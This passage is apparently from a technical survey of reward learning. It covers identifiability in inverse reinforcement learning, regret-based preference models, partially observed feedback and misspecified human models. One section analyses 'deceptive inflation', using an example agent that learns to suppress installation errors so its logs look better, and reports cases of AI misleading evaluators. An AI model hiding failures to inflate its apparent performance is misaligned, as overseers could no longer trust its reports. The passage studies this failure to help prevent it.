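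Skalse and Abate extend this to arbitrarily small changes in the environment, and find that the learned reward can still be as far from the true one as their measure allows. But a small change does serious damage only if the learned rewards are extreme. If breakages rise from 20 to 21 per cent, the learned average for the road can reach 3 only with rewards of −9.6 for an on-time parcel and 50.4 for a broken one. A learner that knows all the rewards lie between 0 and 3 is much safer, because the same change can shift the road's average by at most 0.03, though large changes remain dangerous even with such a limit.

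The result also depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action. But the robot would then assign the road a reward of 2.4 however icy it was, which would be wrong for a customer who cares about parcels.

### Watching people with different discounts or deadlines

The table above suggests a remedy. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward but different discounts are often enough to determine it, except for a constant added everywhere. Apart from that constant, every reward that fits the patient customer gives 1 − c for each minute at the door and 0.9c for choosing the door, for some number c. The log-odds that the less patient customer chooses the door are then

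0.9c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.4c.

If they choose the door 62 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 0.5 and c must be 0, so the customer cares about where the robot is and not about the act of sending it. Different transition probabilities can serve the same purpose as different discounts. The theorem requires the two problems to be value-distinguishing, meaning that no change in the state values, other than adding a constant, could be hidden in both at once. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts.

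One person with a deadline can provide the same contrast. Suppose the robot shuts down at midnight and nothing after that matters. A customer who only likes having the robot at the door chooses the door 71 per cent of the time a minute before the last, but only half the time in the last minute, when they no longer have a reason to choose it. A customer who enjoys the act of sending it there still chooses the door 71 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step and the person's possible actions produce enough variety in the time spent in each state. The learner has to watch many runs because each has only one last minute.

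These results need accurate estimates of behaviour. If the second customer's discount were 0.89 instead of 0.5, that customer would choose the door 70.9 per cent of the time under the first reward in the table and 71.1 per cent under the second. Telling the two rewards apart would take roughly 200,000 choices, compared with about 100 at a discount of 0.5. The learner must also know both discounts and be right that the two people want the same thing, and their behaviour in a single environment cannot establish either of these.

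### Adding tasks to the same reward

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person is exactly optimal and show how a learner can identify the reward by choosing the tasks. Each task adds a known reward to the person's own. Suppose the robot starts at the door and cannot return once it moves to the depot. Each minute at the depot is worth 0, and each minute at the door is worth an unknown amount θ between −1 and 1. If the task adds r to each minute at the door, the customer leaves the robot there when θ + r is positive and moves it to the depot when θ + r is negative.

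Each choice shows whether θ is above or below −r, so the learner can find θ by binary search, as it did for feature weights. Seven demonstrations are enough to find θ to within 0.01. With more states, each demonstration shows the customer's choice in every state, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. The added reward provides a scale, as known probabilities and amounts of money did for comparisons. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a learner that can choose any environment can identify a reward on d states using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε).

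Most learners can't choose their tasks so freely. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause trouble. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. Let θ now be the list of d unknown rewards, and let r be the task's known rewards. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible and acts as if its centre c were the truth. Write x for the share of discounted time that the robot's policy spends in each state, and x* for the person's. When the robot makes a mistake,

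(θ + r)·(x* − x) > ε, but (c + r)·(x* − x) ≤ 0,

because the person's policy is better under the true reward and the robot's is at least as good under c. Subtracting gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > 0, so the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor. Rewards within ε/2 of the truth are never cut away, so the volume can't shrink indefinitely, and the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε). The learner may never identify the reward. For example, if the same task keeps returning, it can copy the first demonstration every time and learn nothing more. But the bound limits how often the learner can surprise the person, which is closer to what the person wants than identifying the reward.

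### Choosing what to teach

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which environments an expert should use to teach a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if the possible trajectories there don't differ in enough ways. For the customer in the earlier example, a scratch was as bad as a delay of between 10 and 15 minutes. If every faster route in one city saves 10 minutes per extra scratch, deliveries there can establish only the lower limit. Establishing the upper limit requires a second city, where the faster routes save 15 minutes per extra scratch and the customer chooses them.

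Larian and colleagues' method lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, then likewise picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. They tested it on small grid worlds, some with lava to avoid, and held out 10 of 50 environments for testing. On the held-out environments, the learned rewards led to zero regret in the plain grids and almost none in the lava grids. Feedback spread at random across environments gave higher regret for the same number of queries. The method used between 4 and 12 environments on average, depending on the task and type of feedback. The teacher in these tests already knows the true weights and never makes a mistake, so the results show how efficient teaching could be, but not how to help a customer who can't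 state their reward.

Larian and colleagues also compare what can be learned from demonstrations and from comparisons. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed the weights further than demonstrations did, since they also rank the bad trajectories against each other. Larian and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice between trajectories, which is accurate only when outcomes are certain. Their result therefore does not contradict the finding by Skalse and colleagues that demonstrations are enough to find an optimal policy while error-free comparisons in general are not.

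### Demonstrators who are still learning

A customer who has just moved to the city may try both routes before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the rewards the person receives.

Their weaker assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the person's average loss per step, compared with the best fixed policy, approaches zero over time. An observer who copies the person's latest choice can then do nearly as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total loss over T deliveries is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). For example, if the customer loses at most 100 over 10,000 deliveries, a robot that always takes the customer's previous route loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per delivery.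 With several states, the robot copies the customer's last choice in each state, and the added 1 becomes the number of states.

The assumption does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the size of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a person who takes the same action every time. This person has no regret if that action is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, or if all actions are equally good. Any estimate must therefore be far from at least one of these rewards, however many observations there are. The person in the proof never explores, so the ambiguity is the same as for optimal behaviour. A customer who explores might reveal more, for instance by giving up on a terrible route sooner than on a mediocre one, but the observer would need to know how the customer learns.

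The stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the truth. The observer records how often the person takes each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies. If the person's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error also approaches zero.

The bound on that error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it can be loose when the person rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the two routes differ in value by 0.4, and the customer's total estimation error after t deliveries is at most √t. After 10,000 deliveries, the bound on the observer's error is about 0.28 if β = 1 and about 1.1 if β = 10, which is larger than the 0.4 gap. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but as with comparisons, more reliable people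 are harder to learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that perfect Boltzmann behaviour is demanding, because the person must weigh every action by an accurate estimate of its value. Neither guarantee covers a customer who has learned the wrong values or whose mistakes follow some other pattern.

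## What the human's judgement is about

Even if a person answers every question carefully, a robot can learn the wrong reward function if it is designed with the wrong assumption about what the answers refer to. The design may assume that the person is judging the actual results of the robot's decisions, when the person is judging the decisions themselves or results that they only believe happened.

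### Outcomes or decisions

Most reward learning from clips applies the Bradley–Terry formula to summed rewards, which researchers call the partial return. In terms of the logistic curve, the formula is

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(summed reward of A − summed reward of B).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

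regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A).

A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal. In a deterministic environment, the regret is V\*(start) − (the sum of the clip's rewards + V\*(end)). The regret model therefore accounts for where a clip begins and ends, which the summed-reward model does not.

Suppose the robot is five steps from the customer's door. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 50. A coin one step in the wrong direction gives a reward of 1, and the robot can collect it once. In clip A the robot takes two steps towards the door. In clip B it takes two steps away and collects the coin. The summed rewards are −2 for A and −1 for B, so a customer who compares these sums picks B 73 per cent of the time. But clip A has no regret, while clip B reduces the best possible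 return from 45 to 42, a regret of 3. A customer who compares regret picks A 95 per cent of the time.

The models also differ in how they treat luck. In the original delivery problem, the road is worth 2.4 on average and the footpath 2, so taking the road involves no regret even if the parcel breaks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes another standard, the change in expected return. This is the summed reward plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start), and it includes both luck and the robot's final position.

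| What the customer compares | Towards the door, or away with a coin | Broken by road, or late by footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Away with a coin, 73% | Late, 88% |
| Regret | Towards the door, 95% | Broken, 60% |
| Change in expected return | Towards the door, 95% | Late, 88% |

When outcomes are certain, all three standards agree on complete runs from the same starting state. The choice among them matters for short clips and for decisions under uncertainty.

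### What each standard reveals

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of regret are always enough to identify the optimal policies. Suppose the person compares all clips of a fixed length, picks the one with less regret more than half the time, and chooses equally often between clips with equal regret. With unlimited data, any reward function and discount that reproduce the person's answers have the same optimal policies as the true ones. This is because the highest-ranked clips have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions, and together they show every optimal action in every state.

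The theorem holds even if the person never makes a mistake. An error-free ranking of the three delivery outcomes couldn't determine the robot's route, but an error-free customer who judges by regret has already weighed the odds, and so ranks both results of taking the road above the footpath. The theorem thus assumes that the person can recognise optimal actions. Its guarantee is also limited, because error-free answers, like optimal demonstrations, don't show which route would be better if more parcels broke.

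Summed reward offers no such guarantee. If the clips are too short, even error-free answers can fail to identify the better choice, with or without randomness. Suppose the robot can give up immediately for a penalty of 10 or finish in two steps with a penalty of 4 each. It should finish, but if the penalty were 6 per step, it should give up. A person comparing single steps would rank them the same way in both cases. The earlier result that a ranking is enough when outcomes are certain applies to complete trajectories, not to clips like these.

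Another problem arises when runs can end at different times. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the human's answers stay the same, whether or not the human makes errors. But the addition can change what the robot should do. A robot that loses 1 per step hurries to the door, but if adding 2 makes it gain 1 per step instead, it may do better by never arriving. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, which is why Skalse and colleagues could recover every reward from comparisons of all possible fragments.

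If each clip is only one step long, the discount has no effect on its summed reward, so we cannot learn from the answers how much the person cares about the future. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications use such comparisons, treating a whole response as one step.

### What people did in a delivery game

To see which standard people use, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects learned and played a game in which a van crosses a grid. Each step costs one or two dollars, depending on the road surface. Coins add a small amount and roadblocks subtract a small amount. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50.

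Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips from a ten-by-ten grid. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and removed subjects who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The regret model predicted held-out answers with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for always predicting even odds. The regret model therefore gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for the summed-reward model, so neither predicts individual answers well. People also tended to favour clips that improved the van's position, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward.

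The researchers then learned reward functions from subsets of the answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than acting at random.

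The van's movements involved no chance, so the experiment can't distinguish regret from change in expected return. The researchers had also taught the subjects the reward function, whereas in most applications the person has no explicit reward function to consult.

### When the learner assumes the wrong standard

Suppose people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the learner then estimates the optimal advantage of each action,

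A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is the regret of that action with a minus sign. It goes on to use this advantage as if it were a reward.

With an exact estimate, the mistake does no harm in the original environment. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Whatever the discount, the highest possible total is therefore 0, and only a policy that always acts optimally reaches it. Training can also be faster, because each action's advantage already reflects its long-term consequences.

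Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the overall level of the scores, so real estimates can all be off by the same amount. On the way to the door, a step forwards has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2. If every score is too high by 1.5, one step back and one forwards together earn 1, so a robot that maximises its total score moves back and forth forever. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still reaches the door.

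Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict which way did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the truly optimal policy ends the episode. Adding steps after the end of an episode to the training clips moves the scores closer to the right level, but not all the way.

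Like other learned rewards, an advantage used as a reward is unreliable when the environment changes. A robot using the original advantages, 0 for the road and −0.4 for the footpath, would still take the road after ice had made it worse than the footpath.

The reverse mistake can be serious even in the original environment. If the customer judges by summed reward, a learner that treats the scores as advantages picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Five steps from the door, the robot goes for the coin, and then every direction scores the same until it is next to the door. Knox and colleagues therefore see some advantage in assuming summed reward when the person's standard is unknown. They warn, however, that errors in the level of the scores can still make a policy seek or avoid the end of a run.

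Their analysis also offers another explanation of how chatbots learn from comparisons. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each response separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score measures only immediate reward, because a clarifying question may be useful mainly for what follows. If people judge by regret, they already take the rest of the conversation into account when they compare responses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also interprets feedback as regret, arguing that people compare a response with better ones they imagine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the regret and immediate-reward models are effectively the same if the task ends after one response.

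### Making the standard easier to meet

Judging regret requires some idea of what an optimal policy would do. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know this. In their model, the person adds a clip's rewards to a rough estimate of the rewards the current policy will get afterwards. A customer who has watched the robot turn back halfway several times can make this estimate without knowing the best route.

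Assmus and colleagues prove that, with suitably chosen clips, training on this standard can follow the same direction of improvement as training on complete runs. Longer clips leave less of the future to estimate, but they are harder to judge, and the method becomes noisier as the number of steps grows.

Another approach, tried by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, is to get people to judge by a chosen standard without changing what they want. Showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip worked well, but this requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training people to apply a standard also worked well in the original task, but in a follow-up they did not carry the standard over to another task, possibly because the procedure tired them. Rewording the question is easier, but its effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. An engineer can therefore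 make the assumed model more accurate through training and interface design, but needs to check that the change holds in the target task.

### When the human cannot see everything

All of these standards assume that the person knows what happened in the clip. Lang and colleagues replace this knowledge with a belief. The person sees an observation o, such as a log file, and gives each possible trajectory s a probability B(s | o). They value the observation at

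apparent return of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s),

and then compare apparent returns with Bradley–Terry errors. A standard learner assumes that the person saw the trajectory itself. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, the learner recovers the apparent returns up to a constant, and training maximises the average apparent return instead of the average true return.

The main example is a software agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts another 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or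 hid a failure.

| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after installing the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A run with a reported failure is worth −4. A run with a hidden failure is worth −5, but the person values its log at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 the agent would have earned by stopping. Since −2 is higher than −4, standard training produces an agent that hides errors. The person would rate reporting higher only if they put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

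Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and when the log shows nothing after the drivers, the person is 90 per cent sure that a failure was hidden. Stopping after the drivers is optimal and earns 1, but it appears to earn −4.4. Trying CUDA and reporting errors both earns and appears to earn −2.5, so training favours it. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the resulting log gives the person less reason to suspect a hidden failure.

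### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe these failures using two kinds of error. A trajectory's overestimation is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation is the amount by which its true return exceeds its apparent return. Either is zero if there is no excess. They average each error over the trajectories a policy produces and compare the policy with a reference policy.

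- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has both a higher average overestimation and a higher average apparent return than the reference policy.
- Overjustification means that the policy has both a lower average underestimation and a lower average true return than the reference policy.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Reducing underestimation usually sounds desirable, but overjustification reduces it at the expense of the actual task.

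Assume again that each trajectory always produces the same observation. Take a truly optimal policy that does not have the highest apparent return, and a policy with the highest apparent return that is not truly optimal. Lang and colleagues prove that the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. The proof uses the identity

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation,

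with every term averaged over the policy's trajectories. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be larger, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. In the example with hidden errors, average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5. In the example with excessive suspicion, average underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0.

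The theorem classifies the possible failures but doesn't show how often they happen or how serious they are. The underlying problem has occurred in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case in which people watching a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites evidence of language models misleading evaluators who had limited time or expertise.

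The problem would disappear if the person knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it. They would expect hidden failures as often as they occurred, so the average apparent return would equal the average true return. In practice, people's beliefs may not keep up with a policy that changes during training.

### When knowing the person's beliefs is enough

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can look for true returns that would explain the answers. Lang and colleagues prove that the answers determine the true return up to a constant exactly when every change in the rewards that alters the return also alters the return the person expects after at least one observation. If a change alters the return but none of these expectations, more comparisons cannot rule it out.

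In the CUDA example, the person's answers do not determine the reward function. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, their answers fit a reward of 10 for both cases just as well as a reward of 0 for success with errors reported and 20 for success with errors suppressed. The second reward function would make suppression optimal. In a simulation of this example, a learner with a correct model of the person's beliefs still chose to hide errors.

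In another of their examples, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work, using an installer that normally reports only failures. Silence after Python could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent didn't try. But rewards add up across steps, so the learner can calculate the value of stopping after Python from three runs that the person can identify with certainty:

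Python, then stop = (Python, then failed NumPy) − (failed NumPy alone) + (do nothing).

The learner knows how probable the person considers each explanation of the silence, so it can calculate the value of a quiet success. In simulations with two levels of trust, a learner with the correct belief model found the optimal policy both times, while a standard learner did not find it either time.

The belief model doesn't have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the return. But the multiplier can be large if some change in the rewards almost averages to zero.

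People are unlikely to assign probabilities to every possible history of a complicated system. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about features, such as whether a parcel is punctual or intact. Their model also covers a person who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

Suppose a customer values punctuality at 1 and an intact parcel at 2. They see only the outside of the box, and assume that the parcel is intact if the box is clean and broken if the box is crushed. They therefore value a clean, punctual box at 3, a clean, late box at 2 and a crushed, late box at 0. The learner can then calculate that a punctual parcel that broke inside a clean box is worth 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, although the customer has never knowingly judged one. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of calculation recovers the true return if the real features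 of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the features that the person perceives in various observations. Their main theorem assumes that the learner knows the value the person places on each observation, but comparisons determine these values only up to a constant.

An engineer won't know exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and has no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models. Adding features makes the person's feedback easier to represent but can introduce new ambiguity.

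The learner may also be unable to observe the full state of the environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers hidden states using an imperfect model of the environment. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward separates the error due to limited comparisons from the error due to the environment model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first kind of error.

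Sometimes the simplest remedy is to show the person more. If the CUDA log included the agent's commands, the person could distinguish the two kinds of successful installation, which would remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few expensive judgements from people who see everything with many cheaper ones from people who don't, or letting people question the agent about what it did. Questioning helps only if the agent's answers are reliable, and the person may be unable to check them.

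## When the assumed model of human error is wrong

Suppose the customer always sends the robot by the footpath. Their rewards may be (3, 2.7, 0), which make the footpath the better route. Or their rewards may be (3, 2, 0), and they wrongly believe that the road breaks half of all parcels, so they expect it to yield only 1.5 on average. A helpful robot would keep to the footpath in the first case but take the road in the second. The methods described so far choose between such explanations by assuming a model of human error.

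### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

A learner might try to infer both the reward and the error model from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work, even with unlimited data. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs.

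1. Behaviour reveals at most the person's policy, p(R).
2. For every reward function, some planner produces that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the same policy.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the true planner and reward either.
5. The learner therefore needs an assumption about the person's values or planner that their behaviour cannot supply.

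The first three steps already imply that the robot's regret could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards, which says that for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible in the environment. Some reward function allows that largest regret, and it can be reversed so that it ranks everything the other way round. Any policy's regrets under the two functions add up to at least the largest regret, so one of them must be at least half of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 3, for example, the road could have a reward of 3 and the footpath 0, or the reverse. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1.5 in both cases, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller one.

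Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the learner favours simple hypotheses, so the fourth step is the surprising one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

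- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The true pair also has an opposite that fits the behaviour just as well. If R is replaced by −R, and p by a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before planning, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new program is about as long as the old one. According to this pair, the customer wants broken parcels but plans as if to avoid them. A robot that accepted it would do the worst thing possible under the customer's real values.

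Complexity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. They also conjecture, with evidence but no proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the useless ones. A full account of a person's planner would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine by less. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as they do about Allais's lotteries. The argument doesn't depend much on this conjecture, because the opposite pair is about as simple as the true one either way.

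Further observation doesn't help the robot decide between R and −R. If it starts out thinking R three times as likely as −R, it will still think so after a million observations. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to two theories of physics that always give the same predictions, so no data can change their relative probability. A physicist can ignore the difference between the theories, but the robot has to act on one of the rewards.

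### Christiano's problem and three replies

Paul Christiano had raised a similar difficulty in an essay on the website Arbital, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He examines a plan in which a machine observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and helps. In the "easy" version, the machine has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, but it still has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. A learner that treats the person as perfectly rational will end up with something like the second useless pair above. A robot that maximises that reward copies the person, so it would take the footpath forever for the customer with the false belief.

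One reply is to add the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. To rule out the opposite pair, the engineer need only assume that the customer usually picks an intact parcel over a broken one when both are in front of them. Separating unusual values from a false belief about the road takes a more specific assumption, for instance that customers choose well when told the true odds. The engineer can then ask about gambles with stated odds, as described earlier, and rely on those answers more than on the customer's everyday choices.

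Another reply is to learn people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future. A more general method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person. An engineer could also give people tasks with known rewards, learn from their behavior how they plan, and use that to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. Each method adds an assumption: that the person has one of the specified biases, is nearly rational, or plans the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues tried learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge.

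A learner can also use other evidence, such as how long people take to answer. This may help in practice, but the learner still needs an assumption about how response time relates to value, because for any reward, some planner produces the same choices and response times.

### Which wrong models do no harm

Some assumption about human behaviour is unavoidable, so it matters how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate answer this for a learner with unlimited data from demonstrations. Let f be the learner's model of how a reward produces behaviour, and let g be the true process. The learner observes g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and infers a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R\*, meaning either that it has the same optimal policies or that it ranks all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can produce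 any behaviour that g can, and that the learner would infer a reward equivalent to R\* if f were correct.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong rationality parameter β |
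| Maximum-entropy | No simple description known | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |
| Optimal, taking every optimal action sometimes | None | None |

The Boltzmann model tolerates so much because the learner gives the highest value to the most frequent action. Suppose the customer takes the road 50 per cent of the time, a tram route 30 per cent and the footpath 20 per cent, although the footpath is better than the tram. The learner will wrongly rank the tram above the footpath, but it will still correctly rank the road first. A learner that assumes optimality lacks this protection because it treats every observed action as optimal, including slips.

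This tolerance doesn't extend to systematic mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover a customer who usually takes the footpath because of a false belief, and the learner will conclude that the footpath is best. None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount or in the transition probabilities that guided the person's choices.

Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, designed so that a small distance guarantees low regret relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. If the model has even a slight error in the discount or the transition probabilities, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed. If the person's policy differs slightly from the model's prediction in unexplained ways,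 no bound below 1 can be guaranteed when the model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are.

The result about small changes relies on people who are almost indifferent between the options. If the customer's rewards were 0.003, 0.002 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational customer would take the road 50.01 per cent of the time, and a customer with the opposite rewards would take it 49.99 per cent of the time. Mistaking one customer for the other reverses the ranking of the routes but reduces the reward by only 0.0004 per delivery. Skalse and Abate recognise that the problem arises when rewards are close to zero and suggest excluding such rewards.

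### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach both a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion about how error in the human model affects the learned reward. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and those the model predicts, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

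Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as setting the robot's speed. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible squared error. Suppose the data contain 20 speeds. The constructed person has a reward far from the one the learner infers, and has a spike of probability at each of those 20 speeds. The spikes are so narrow that they barely change the overall pattern of choices, but they make the recorded speeds the person's most likely choices. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person is tailored to the data. Such a person would also almost always choose speeds outside the spikes, so a typical data set from them would look different.

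The condition that restores a guarantee is strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ that gives the person's choices the highest average log-probability. By the curvature condition, the average for the true θ is lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true θ and the learner's. No distribution can predict the person better than their own choice probabilities do, so the average for the true θ is lower by at most the divergence. Together, these inequalities give the bound. This version of the proof needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues also impose it on the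 person.

For a logistic choice between two options, let θ be the gap in reward. Then c is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap allowed. Suppose the true gap is 1, the largest gap allowed is 3, and the person answers at random a tenth of the time without the learner knowing. The person then picks the better option 70.8 per cent of the time instead of 73.1, so the learner infers a gap of 0.89. The divergence is 0.0013 and c is 0.045, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.24, about twice the actual error of 0.11. As the largest gap allowed increases, c approaches zero and the bound becomes useless, just as the number of comparisons needed grew when the link function was nearly flat.

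Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities can cause, in proportion to the size of the mistake. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who find that even tiny mistakes of this kind can ruin the reward. The robot's two waiting places show how both can be right. The customer has a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each minute at the door, so the log-odds of choosing the door are 0.9. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.89 accepts any reward D for each minute at the door and any reward C for choosing it, as long as

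0.89D + C = 0.9.

If the learner knows that only the location matters, then C = 0 and D = 1.01, which is almost right. Otherwise, D = −100 and C = 89.9 also fit. At the true discount, choosing the door is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 89.9 = −0.1, so the robot waits at the depot. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the data identify a single reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every reward that fits. Small errors in the model are therefore much less dangerous when the engineer has good reasons to restrict the reward.

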